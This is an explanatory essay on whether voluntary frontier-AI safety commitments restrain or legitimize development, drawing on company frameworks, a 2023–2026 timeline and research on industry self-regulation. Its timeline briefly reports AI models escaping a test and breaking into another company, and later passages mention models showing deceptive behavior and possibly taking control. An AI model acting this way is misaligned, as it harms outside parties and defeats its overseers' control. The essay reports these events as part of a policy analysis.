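# Do voluntary safety commitments restrain frontier AI development or legitimize it?

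## What the commitments are and what it would mean for them to be a license

Voluntary safety commitments are promises by companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to test those models for severe dangers, and to hold them back or add protections if the tests turn out badly. Companies began making these promises in 2023, and no legislature required the first ones. The companies wrote many of the terms themselves, and some now want a version of them in law. Supporters think the promises slow dangerous work, while critics think they mostly make continuing it acceptable.

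The promises might slow scaling, which means making models more capable by using more computing power, more data and better training methods. A company first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text. It then usually adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Developers can be fairly sure that the next model will be better, but much less sure what it will be better at. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' early assessment of the companies' promises, reported that the computing power behind training runs had doubled about every six months since 2015 and that test scores had risen steadily. It remained hard to predict which abilities would come next. A run meant to produce a better programmer may also produce a model that is better at breaking into computer networks, which is why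 so many of the promises are conditional on what a model turns out to be able to do.

### Three kinds of commitment

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release. Eight include conditions for halting development, and the other four contain no such conditions,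 so they leave the company free to continue. A company's pre-release safety work consists of the evaluations, misuse safeguards and security measures that its framework calls for before further training or release.

A pledge to a government is a single text that several companies sign, at a summit or beside a head of government. Its wording is usually broader than that of a framework. Examples include the White House pledges of 2023, the Seoul summit commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026.

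Under a testing agreement, a company lets an AI safety institute examine its models, often before release. These institutes are government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, President Trump also ordered agencies to work out with developers a voluntary framework for secure early access to frontier models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The resulting framework was confidential, and in September the advocacy group ARI asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In a private variant of these arrangements, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

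The commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, a large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, although the company still decides much of what goes into it.

### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- July 2023: Seven American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among them, give the White House a set of voluntary safety pledges.
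- September 2023: Anthropic's framework, the first of its kind, takes effect; by July 2026 the company has reached version 3.4, as Anthropic (2026) records.
- November 2023: Britain holds the first AI Safety Summit, having asked companies beforehand for their scaling policies.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in a trial version.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks.
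- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.
- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute; the US institute becomes CAISI in June.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its framework from top to bottom.
- June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access.
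- July 2026: OpenAI models get out of a test and break into the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI slows work on a model named Astra because of its possible hacking ability, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026).
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.
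- 1 September 2026: OpenAI concludes, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that Astra is its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of six companies sign an accord on internal controls and outside audits, described by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI presents its first embedded evaluators, from four outside organizations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.
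- 30 November 2026: Anthropic discloses that it has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

### A conditional commitment, worked through

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place before going further". Take a company with the following rule. If a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon, the company will not release it until two safeguards work. One is a set of filters that block such help. The other is security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with which they could run it themselves. (The "if" part is close to a threshold Anthropic had in force in 2025.)

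The company finishes training a model and tests it. The testers try hard to draw out its abilities, because a weaker effort would miss some that a determined user could find. Seven of the twelve frameworks METR counted include an intention to test this way. The model crosses the threshold. The filters work, but the security project needs another eight weeks, and a rival expects to release a comparable model in four.

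The company can delay the release and lose sales, release the model and break its commitment, or reinterpret the commitment by deciding that "significantly" requires more help than this model gave or by narrowing the class of thieves that the security has to stop. It might also compromise by releasing the model only to customers it has vetted. The rule favors delay, but nothing outside the company enforces it. The Federation of American Scientists saw early on that the rule might fail because phrases like a "substantial increase" in risk have no agreed meaning and safeguards cost money, which gives a developer a reason to interpret the phrases in its own favor.

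Tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI first announced only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

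A promise can also change what a company does without delaying a release. If the company had seen the problem coming and started its security project a year earlier, the model would have gone out on time and no newspaper would have reported a pause. Holding back a release also does not stop work inside the company, where staff can use the new model to help build the next one. OpenAI's framework has two levels partly for this reason. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

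### Three senses of "license"

No one in the United States issues licenses for frontier models, and Trump's June 2026 order explicitly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting. Critics who call voluntary commitments a license are using the word more loosely, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

A license may mean tacit permission from government, where officials know what the companies are building, have their promises, and don't intervene. The September accord looks like a clear case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the companies' promises secure this permission only if officials would otherwise have stepped in. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and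 Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, so it is doubtful that the accord made him much less likely to intervene. The same text could have a much greater effect on a president or a Congress keener to regulate.

License can also mean acceptance by the public, customers, staff and investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its training delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Earlier that month, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company may therefore have this license from its shareholders but not from its critics, so acceptance by one group is weak evidence of acceptance by another.

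The remaining sense of "license" is a company's own belief that it may proceed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly because he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A framework supports such a belief with a procedure in which staff run the tests and, if the model stays under the threshold or the safeguards are ready, continue with a clear conscience. The Federation of American Scientists preferred OpenAI's term "Preparedness Framework" because "Responsible Scaling Policy" presupposes scaling by default. A careful developer ought to believe it may proceed if the tests are good, but if they are poor, the procedure makes the company more confident than it should be.

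### Binding and legitimizing

Here, a commitment is binding if it makes a company act differently than it otherwise would. A promise that nobody can enforce in court may still be binding in this sense, and a promise with moral force may not be. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but that leaves open whether any signatory will do anything new.

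A commitment legitimizes AI development if it makes continued development more acceptable to governments, the public, staff, customers or investors. One possible consequence is forestalling, where self-regulation makes a law less likely or weaker. The Federation of American Scientists thought the frameworks were a net good but warned that companies could reduce the perceived need for regulation by appearing safety-conscious. Forestalling differs from federal preemption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

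A commitment binds a company if the company would have acted differently without it, and it legitimizes AI development if other people would otherwise have found that development less acceptable. A commitment can do both, either one, or neither.

- Binding and legitimizing: Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is a plausible example. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and investors evidently did not mind. There are doubts about the binding half. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive choice, and outsiders cannot tell when training would otherwise have begun.
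- Binding without legitimizing: OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had slowed scaling to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. The public heard this along with the news of the Hugging Face break-in, and six weeks later Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was still citing such hacking incidents as a reason to distrust self-policing. A purer example would be a training run that a company quietly cancels under an internal rule. Outsiders would probably never hear of it, so the public record is likely to undercount this kind.
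- Legitimizing without binding: this is what decoupling produces, when an organization adopts a formal policy that leaves its daily practice largely unchanged. Parts of the September accord may qualify. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised them before, and Trump could nonetheless praise "tremendous self-policing".
- Neither: twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025, on METR's figures, and twelve had published a framework. It is hard to see whom the missing eight documents could reassure, or what they could restrain.

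The two properties may still be connected in practice. The Federation of American Scientists described promises to pause as "costly signals" of seriousness, and a promise ought to persuade more people if it visibly requires a sacrifice. If so, the commitments that restrain a company most could also win it the most acceptance. However, a promise to pause requires very little sacrifice until a model reaches the threshold.

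### What each view predicts

The view that commitments restrain companies and the view that they serve as a license lead to different expectations, at least four of which outsiders can check. Delays, early safeguards and the handling of thresholds are mainly evidence about whether commitments bind companies. The use of pledges in arguments over bills is evidence about whether commitments legitimize development and forestall legislation. Proof that a company gave up money for safety would therefore not refute the critics, nor would proof that a lobbyist cited a framework to a legislator show that the framework failed to bind the company.

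- Delays that cost money. If commitments restrain, releases and training runs should slip when a safeguard is missing, including when a rival stands to gain. If they are mostly a license, pauses should be rare and short, and should fall where the company had little to lose. A delay is better evidence when the company names the safeguard it is waiting for, and worse when a shortage of chips or an unfinished product would explain it equally well.
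- Safeguards bought early. A company that takes its thresholds seriously should spend on protection before a model reaches them. Anthropic described its plans for a higher level of safeguards in October 2024, while it was still building them. In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports finishing an automated system for finding holes in its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. Companies choose their own targets, however, and may choose easy ones. Cost is a useful second check: OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, though OpenAI introduced it after the break-in. On the license view, safeguards should come late or cost little.
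- Thresholds moved when reached. Critics expect companies to loosen a requirement, or redefine it, at about the moment it would begin to hurt. Supporters expect revisions to come well before that moment, or to make the rules stricter. Both sides can agree that frameworks need revising as knowledge improves, so the evidence lies in the timing and direction of each change. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra neared a critical threshold, which fits the critics' timing but does not by itself reveal the direction.
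- Pledges cited against bills. On the license view, companies and friendly officials should point to voluntary commitments as a reason to reject or weaken legislation. On the view that commitments prepare the ground for law, bills should borrow their terms and companies should support those bills. The accord contains a sentence allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Amodei offers Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps toward a law he wants Congress to pass. Borrowed terms can still be weak ones. The comparison that matters is with the bill legislators would have passed if the companies had promised nothing.

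## Theories of why companies regulate themselves

A company has no obvious reason to promise to hold back its own product. The people who designed the first safety frameworks think such a promise can change what companies do by settling hard decisions early, setting a standard that rivals feel they have to match, and giving legislators something to copy. Economists and sociologists who studied older industries have less flattering explanations. A pledge may be the easiest way to avoid a law, or a document that an organization needs to have but doesn't need to follow.

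### Deciding before the pressure arrives

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, set out the reasoning behind them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a rule about weapons advice that uses rough numbers. Under it, the developer needs safeguards in place once a model gives a novice with perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should not even store the model.

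People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule. Those who expect it soon think the rule will soon produce safeguards, and those who think it will never arrive expect the rule to require little beyond some testing. Test designers can also use the rule to decide what to look for, and a company's security staff can treat it as something like a deadline.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's framework, gave a blunter reason for committing early: companies and governments give up potential future value much more willingly than value they already have. He argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development, rather than a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it, and he advised people campaigning for a pause to campaign for frameworks that contain that condition.

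His plan depended on the fact that testers could tell fairly reliably whether a model was able to do something dangerous if it tried, but did not know how to tell whether it would try. Early frameworks could therefore rely on tests of ability and leave an explicit gap for models that might be capable of taking control from humans. If researchers had not filled the gap by the time such models arrived, companies would have to stop scaling and move their resources into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

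A company can sign such a promise now and bear the burden only later, so its willingness to sign is poor evidence that it will comply. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a sensible commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once models showed deceptive or misaligned behavior, and that development has continued even though models have since shown such behavior or come close to it.

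Critics with a background in industrial risk management objected that capability thresholds measure the wrong thing. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard in that field, an organization decides how much risk it will accept and then checks its activities against that level. American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the theoretical chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per year. Anthropic's first framework said only that models at one of its levels were "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world on their own, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. Without a stated probability, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a failure resulted from a badly chosen threshold or from bad luck.

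Engineers can quantify a reactor's risk because they understand reactors, but nobody understands a large model nearly as well. A company could publish a figure for a model's risk, but it might be little better than a verbal description. Critics see that ignorance as a reason not to build the model, while the frameworks' designers took it as a reason to start from what testers can observe and improve the rules later. Defenders largely conceded that the early frameworks were insufficient, and thought the real disagreement was over whether weak early rules make stronger ones easier to get.

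METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) offered an escape clause to companies worried about reckless rivals. If a company found others' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted its other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, it could in some circumstances continue its own scaling. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The same critics called this the "white knight clause" and pointed out that every leading developer believes it is one of the good ones. Karnofsky defended such clauses, arguing that a rule slowing only careful companies could leave careless ones in front.

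By February 2026, Karnofsky had spent a year working full-time at Anthropic, mainly on its framework. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a specific example of the theory working. He believes the framework made Anthropic's models much more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) on chemical and biological weapons. This required people to build filters, engineers to fit them into production systems, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners selling the models on other platforms to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public commitment, with a senior officer responsible for it, got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but if his account is right, the commitment was binding.

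The next level of safeguards went worse. It seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. If Anthropic had concluded that a model crossed the relevant threshold, following its own rules would have done the company great damage, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he pushed for the revision that removed the implied promise to pause even if other developers didn't. He now thinks commitments work best when the target is both ambitious and achievable.

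This is a problem for the idea of deciding before the pressure arrives. Anthropic's early decision moved the pressure from the question of whether to pause to the question of whether the model was dangerous, which is arguably worse. Karnofsky also says that a unilateral pause was never a core goal. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the framework was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

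The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, written just after the Seoul summit of 2024, makes the simplest objection, that companies can break these promises without serious repercussions and that the profit motive weakens good intentions. The Center accepted that frameworks were useful as one layer of defense, but thought they no longer deserved most of the safety movement's political energy, which could go toward establishing legal duties for chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers.

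One reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries replied that breaking them has more serious consequences than this suggests. A company that does so looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff. It may face a claim for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product, and a claim for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organizations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. Wildeford (2025) adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that starts as a pledge can become part of the legal standard of reasonable care. Most of these consequences arise only if someone outside the company learns of the breach.

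### Giving rivals something to match

Anthropic's founders wanted to influence other AI companies as well as restrain their own. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei restated this strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other developers can adopt, its risk analyses improve public oversight, and its reputation attracts staff and customers whom rivals also want. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

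He concludes that Anthropic can make AI safer overall than it would be without the company. He concedes, however, that the mechanism has a stronger effect when Anthropic is in the lead, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real and rather likes it, though he worries that candidates may cite whatever practice they think will please Anthropic, giving rivals a false impression of what matters. His main objection is that Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. That could be worthwhile if the best practices were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the industry speeds up without gaining enough safety to compensate. Amodei also admits that a company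 in second place can still have some success in pulling up other companies' practices, which weakens the argument for being first. Nobody has measured how much weaker its influence would be.

The spread of frameworks from Anthropic to eleven other companies is some evidence that companies match each other, but a government deadline explains much of the growth. The companies at the Seoul summit had promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, who was there, describes Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all publishing theirs around that time. The deadline explains that timing better than lost recruits do. Amodei's mechanism may have had more effect on what the frameworks contain, or on the use of techniques such as jailbreak filters, but his evidence for it is mostly his own experience.

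Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, GovAI judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. GovAI hoped rivals would copy the new public risk reports introduced with the change, but feared they would instead use the loosening as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

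### Supplying drafts for law

None of the early advocates thought voluntary promises would be enough. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea behind responsible scaling policies, guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He thought this could still leave private companies imposing a 1% risk of human extinction, and that people could reasonably refuse to call that responsible. He wanted regulation, and supported these policies partly because he expected them to make regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it harder.

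Christiano argued that frameworks would show legislators what companies could already do and give critics something definite to attack. He also thought they would "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary". He meant that caution would become more acceptable, while critics worry that frameworks legitimize frontier development. Both effects could plausibly come from the same document, since a senator might conclude from it that the danger is real enough to need rules and that the company already has some.

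Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with a market in which 80% of companies follow a safety standard and the rest don't, because the remedy is obvious. He also expected early successes to build political influence for later ones. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and government later based formal rules on them. He notes that aviation had decades to do this. It could also learn from crashes that killed only some of the people who flew.

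A critical commenter on Christiano's essay expected the opposite effect. The commenter argued that if companies write the first rules and then lobby governments to adopt them, the public will feel safe and the companies will get regulation they find acceptable. METR had heard similar worries. A month after publishing its case for frameworks, it edited the text to say that it did not intend the frameworks as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

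These positions depend on different guesses about what would have happened without the frameworks. Christiano had mostly recommended them where the likely alternative seemed to be doing less, while the commenter feared they would displace something stronger.

In a 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky imagined companies experimenting for a year or two before formal standards and outside audits emerged. He thought the practices would be ready for legislators in perhaps two years. California moved a little faster, enacting Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. By Karnofsky's later account, though, legislators had copied the form of the commitments much more than the demanding parts. A requirement to have something like a framework was a large part of the most promising regulation, but no law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions.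 Officials cared a great deal about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry, so they found it easiest to require what companies were already doing.

If laws copy voluntary practice in this way, they mostly stop companies from backsliding and bring laggards up to the same standard. Voluntary practice gives legislators no draft of the measures companies have been unwilling to adopt. In early 2025 a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* thought Hubinger's plan already looked worse than it had, because there was no likely route to 80% of companies having reasonable frameworks in time and Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for its own next safety level. The commenter suggested that frameworks might be "pauses done right" if international regulation enforced them. Hubinger replied that government had always been the second step in his plan.

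### When a pledge takes the place of a law

In one economic theory, companies regulate themselves to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. Firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers who want less pollution then decide whether to campaign for a law. Consumers have to inform themselves, organize and lobby, so they campaign only if the law would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Firms that foresee this can reduce pollution just enough to make consumers better off and a campaign no longer worthwhile.

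In a hypothetical example, an industry does 100 units of harm to the public. A law would cut the harm to 40 and cost the firms 30, but the public would have to spend 25 to get it passed. Without a pledge, the law would spare the public 60 units of harm, so the public campaigns for it. If the firms offer a pledge that costs them 10 and cuts the harm to 60, the law would reduce harm by only another 20. That is less than the 25 it would cost the public to pass, so the public does not campaign.

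| Invented case | Harm | Cost to firms | Cost of passing the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, no law | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Law | 40 | 30 | 25 | 95 |
| Pledge, kept | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Pledge, believed but empty | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 |

The firms prefer the kept pledge because it costs them 10, while the law would cost them 30. The public is also better off, since it suffers harm of 60 under the pledge but would bear 65 with the law (40 in harm and 25 for the campaign). Evidence that a pledge forestalled a law therefore does not show that the pledge hurt anyone. Still, the firms have no reason to reduce harm more than they need to in order to prevent a campaign. A campaign stops being worthwhile once harm falls below 65, so a pledge that reduced harm only to 64 would serve the firms just as well.

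Suppose instead that nobody can see what the firms do. They spend 1 on announcing the pledge and save the other 9. The public believes that harm has fallen to 60 and drops its campaign, but harm stays at 100. The total of 101 is worse than the law, and slightly worse than having neither pledge nor law. The same pledge can produce the best total in the table or the worst, depending on whether the firms keep it and whether anyone can check, since unmonitored firms save money by breaking it.

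The cost of passing the law also matters. If a scandal lowered it from 25 to 15, the law's extra 20 would again be worth fighting for, even if the firms had kept their pledge, and they would have to offer more. Real companies should therefore restrain themselves more when regulation looks likely. Maxwell and his coauthors found this pattern in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and where membership rose, firms cut their releases. A wish to avoid a law can thus produce real restraint. The theory also holds that a modest pledge makes people less eager for a law, and *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found this effect in experiments with voters, activists and officials.

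But companies can forestall a law only if one might otherwise pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that programs offering publicity and modest technical help to firms that meet environmental goals may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. In that case, the weak agreement results from the absence of a law and does not cause it. The White House accord of September 2026 could be an example, given how little interest the president had in regulating. If so, it would be wrong to blame the accord for the full difference between what it achieves and what a strong statute would have achieved.

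Some pledges cost nothing because the company already wanted to do what it promised. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions the suggestion that pollution is often a sign of inefficient production, so that cleaning up also saves money. AI companies have a similar reason to protect their model weights, which are valuable trade secrets as well as dangerous if stolen. A framework that requires ordinary security against thieves may require only what the company would have bought anyway. Security that can withstand a foreign intelligence service is harder to explain this way.

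### Policies that stay on paper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, described a process that, unlike the economists' accounts, does not require firms to calculate. Modern societies have shared ideas about what a proper organization looks like: it has certain departments, professional staff and written procedures. An organization that adopts these gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive, whether or not they help it do its work. Often they hinder it. The organization then keeps the formal structure but lets daily practice diverge from it, which is called decoupling. It avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap, and its members assume that everybody is acting in good faith.

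A company can adopt a safety framework that doesn't influence its release decisions without anyone lying. It could hire sincere people to write the framework, give them a budget and a page on its website, and exclude them from decisions about release dates. If safety frameworks spread this way, they should come to resemble each other, and they should appear even at companies that face no serious threat of regulation.

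The policies do resemble one another, but this is weak evidence, because companies would also converge on a common form if METR's original outline was a good one. Evidence from inside companies is more informative. Karnofsky's account counts against decoupling in at least one case, because it describes a published report affecting daily decisions at Anthropic. After the company published the report, which covered its weapons safeguards, staff who wanted to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked often met the objection that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

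He is less hopeful about companies that made a commitment only to look good. He expects such a commitment to have little or no effect, and expects the company to drop it once keeping it would clearly hurt the business. He also warns that when a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people implementing it, they may work hard to follow its wording and forget its purpose. On this view, a policy can be part of daily work while its demands are small and become decoupled from that work as they grow, even if its text stays the same.

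### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the best-known test of these ideas outside AI. Its American trade association started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after the deadly 1984 chemical accident in Bhopal, India. The program was a response to what *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes as negative public perception of the industry. Members had to adopt codes of good practice on the environment, health and safety, but in its first decade the program had no explicit penalties for ignoring them.

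Some theorists expected Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, to work even without sanctions. They thought managers would learn from each other, peers would press lagging firms to improve, and good practice would become normal. Skeptics expected firms to join for the reputation and avoid the expense of complying. King and Lenox (2000) tested both predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the federal government. They compared each factory's emissions with what was typical for its size and line of business, then compared members of the program with chemical firms outside it.

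King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, and that after it began, members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even powerful pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Lenox later described three ways such a program goes wrong. The worst performers have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they join first (adverse selection). Members who have the label can relax (moral hazard). Firms that stay out share in the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). A frontier AI company could do any of these. Free riding may matter most, because an accident at one developer that never signed anything would damage all the others.

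The study may understate Responsible Care's effect. It compared members with non-members, so it would miss any cleanup the program encouraged across the whole industry. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry as a whole had become cleaner over time, but he credited public pressure and more efficient production. By 2002 the industry could also answer that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

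King came to see Responsible Care as partly a success. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the program achieve its promise. He writes that effective programs discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. The embedded evaluators now working with OpenAI and, according to Amodei, with Anthropic are an attempt at such a check.

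In the chemical case, a law already required every large factory, member or not, to report its emissions in comparable units, so King and Lenox could show that members were lagging. Frontier AI developers publish test results and risk reports, but they choose many of the tests themselves and have no agreed unit for comparing the dangers. If a voluntary AI program failed in the same way, researchers might take much longer to detect it.

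### Pledges in a race

AI companies may be racing to be first to a single enormous prize, which Responsible Care's members were not. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his collaborators have modeled such a race with evolutionary game theory, in which a population of players gradually copies whichever strategy earns more. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, presents the basic model, in which two developers compete for a prize and each can take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a developer faster, but with some probability it causes a disaster that wipes out that developer's gains. Two equally fast developers share the prize, but a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster.

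Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the race is so short that the prize outweighs everything else. If two competing developers are both careless, they finish sooner, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much to them per unit of time, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Together they do better being careful if the probability of disaster exceeds a third. But each developer's best choice also depends on how it would do against a careless rival, and a careful developer gets nothing against one. Facing an even mix of careful and careless rivals, a careful developer gets a quarter of the prize on average. A careless one gets three quarters, times 1.5, times the chance of avoiding disaster. An individual developer therefore does better being careful only if the probability of disaster is above about 78%.

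Between a third and 78%, everyone would be better off being careful, but the population drifts toward carelessness. Below a third, speed is better for the group too, at least in the model. But the only harm from a disaster in the model is the loss of the careless developer's own gains. Including harm to everyone else would lower the point at which caution becomes worthwhile, perhaps by a lot.

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues added voluntary pledges to a model of the AI race in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022). They found that punishing all risky behavior can make matters worse, because it also suppresses fast development where the danger is low. In their alternative, developers may agree beforehand to act safely, and peers or an institution penalize only those who sign and then break the agreement. This arrangement produced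 good outcomes, by the model's own measure, in every short race they examined.

The model therefore supports commitments that companies join voluntarily but must then keep, with someone able to detect and penalize breaches. Publicly announcing a framework that a company can rewrite whenever it likes leaves it closer to the original race.

Karnofsky doubts that today's competition fits this model. The model assumes that developers face the same danger and the same prize, so in the middle range they would all prefer mutual caution if they could rely on each other. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever assurances they received. If he is right, penalties for breaking a pledge would not restrain the companies that matter most, because they would not sign one.

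## Experiments on whether pledges weaken support for regulation

The idea that pledges forestall laws assumes that people want a law less once they know of a pledge. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who hears about a company's promise, then asking everyone about a proposed law. Because the choice is random, a clear difference between the two groups' answers is good evidence that hearing about the promise changed minds. Nearly all such experiments concern environmental policy, and their results differ on how much a pledge matters.

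### Pledges and environmental laws

The main evidence for a strong effect comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University. They asked voters, government officials, and activists reached through the conservation group Audubon to consider voluntary programs in which firms limited their own environmental impact. Modest programs reduced demand for harsher regulation in all three groups, most of all when every company in an industry joined.

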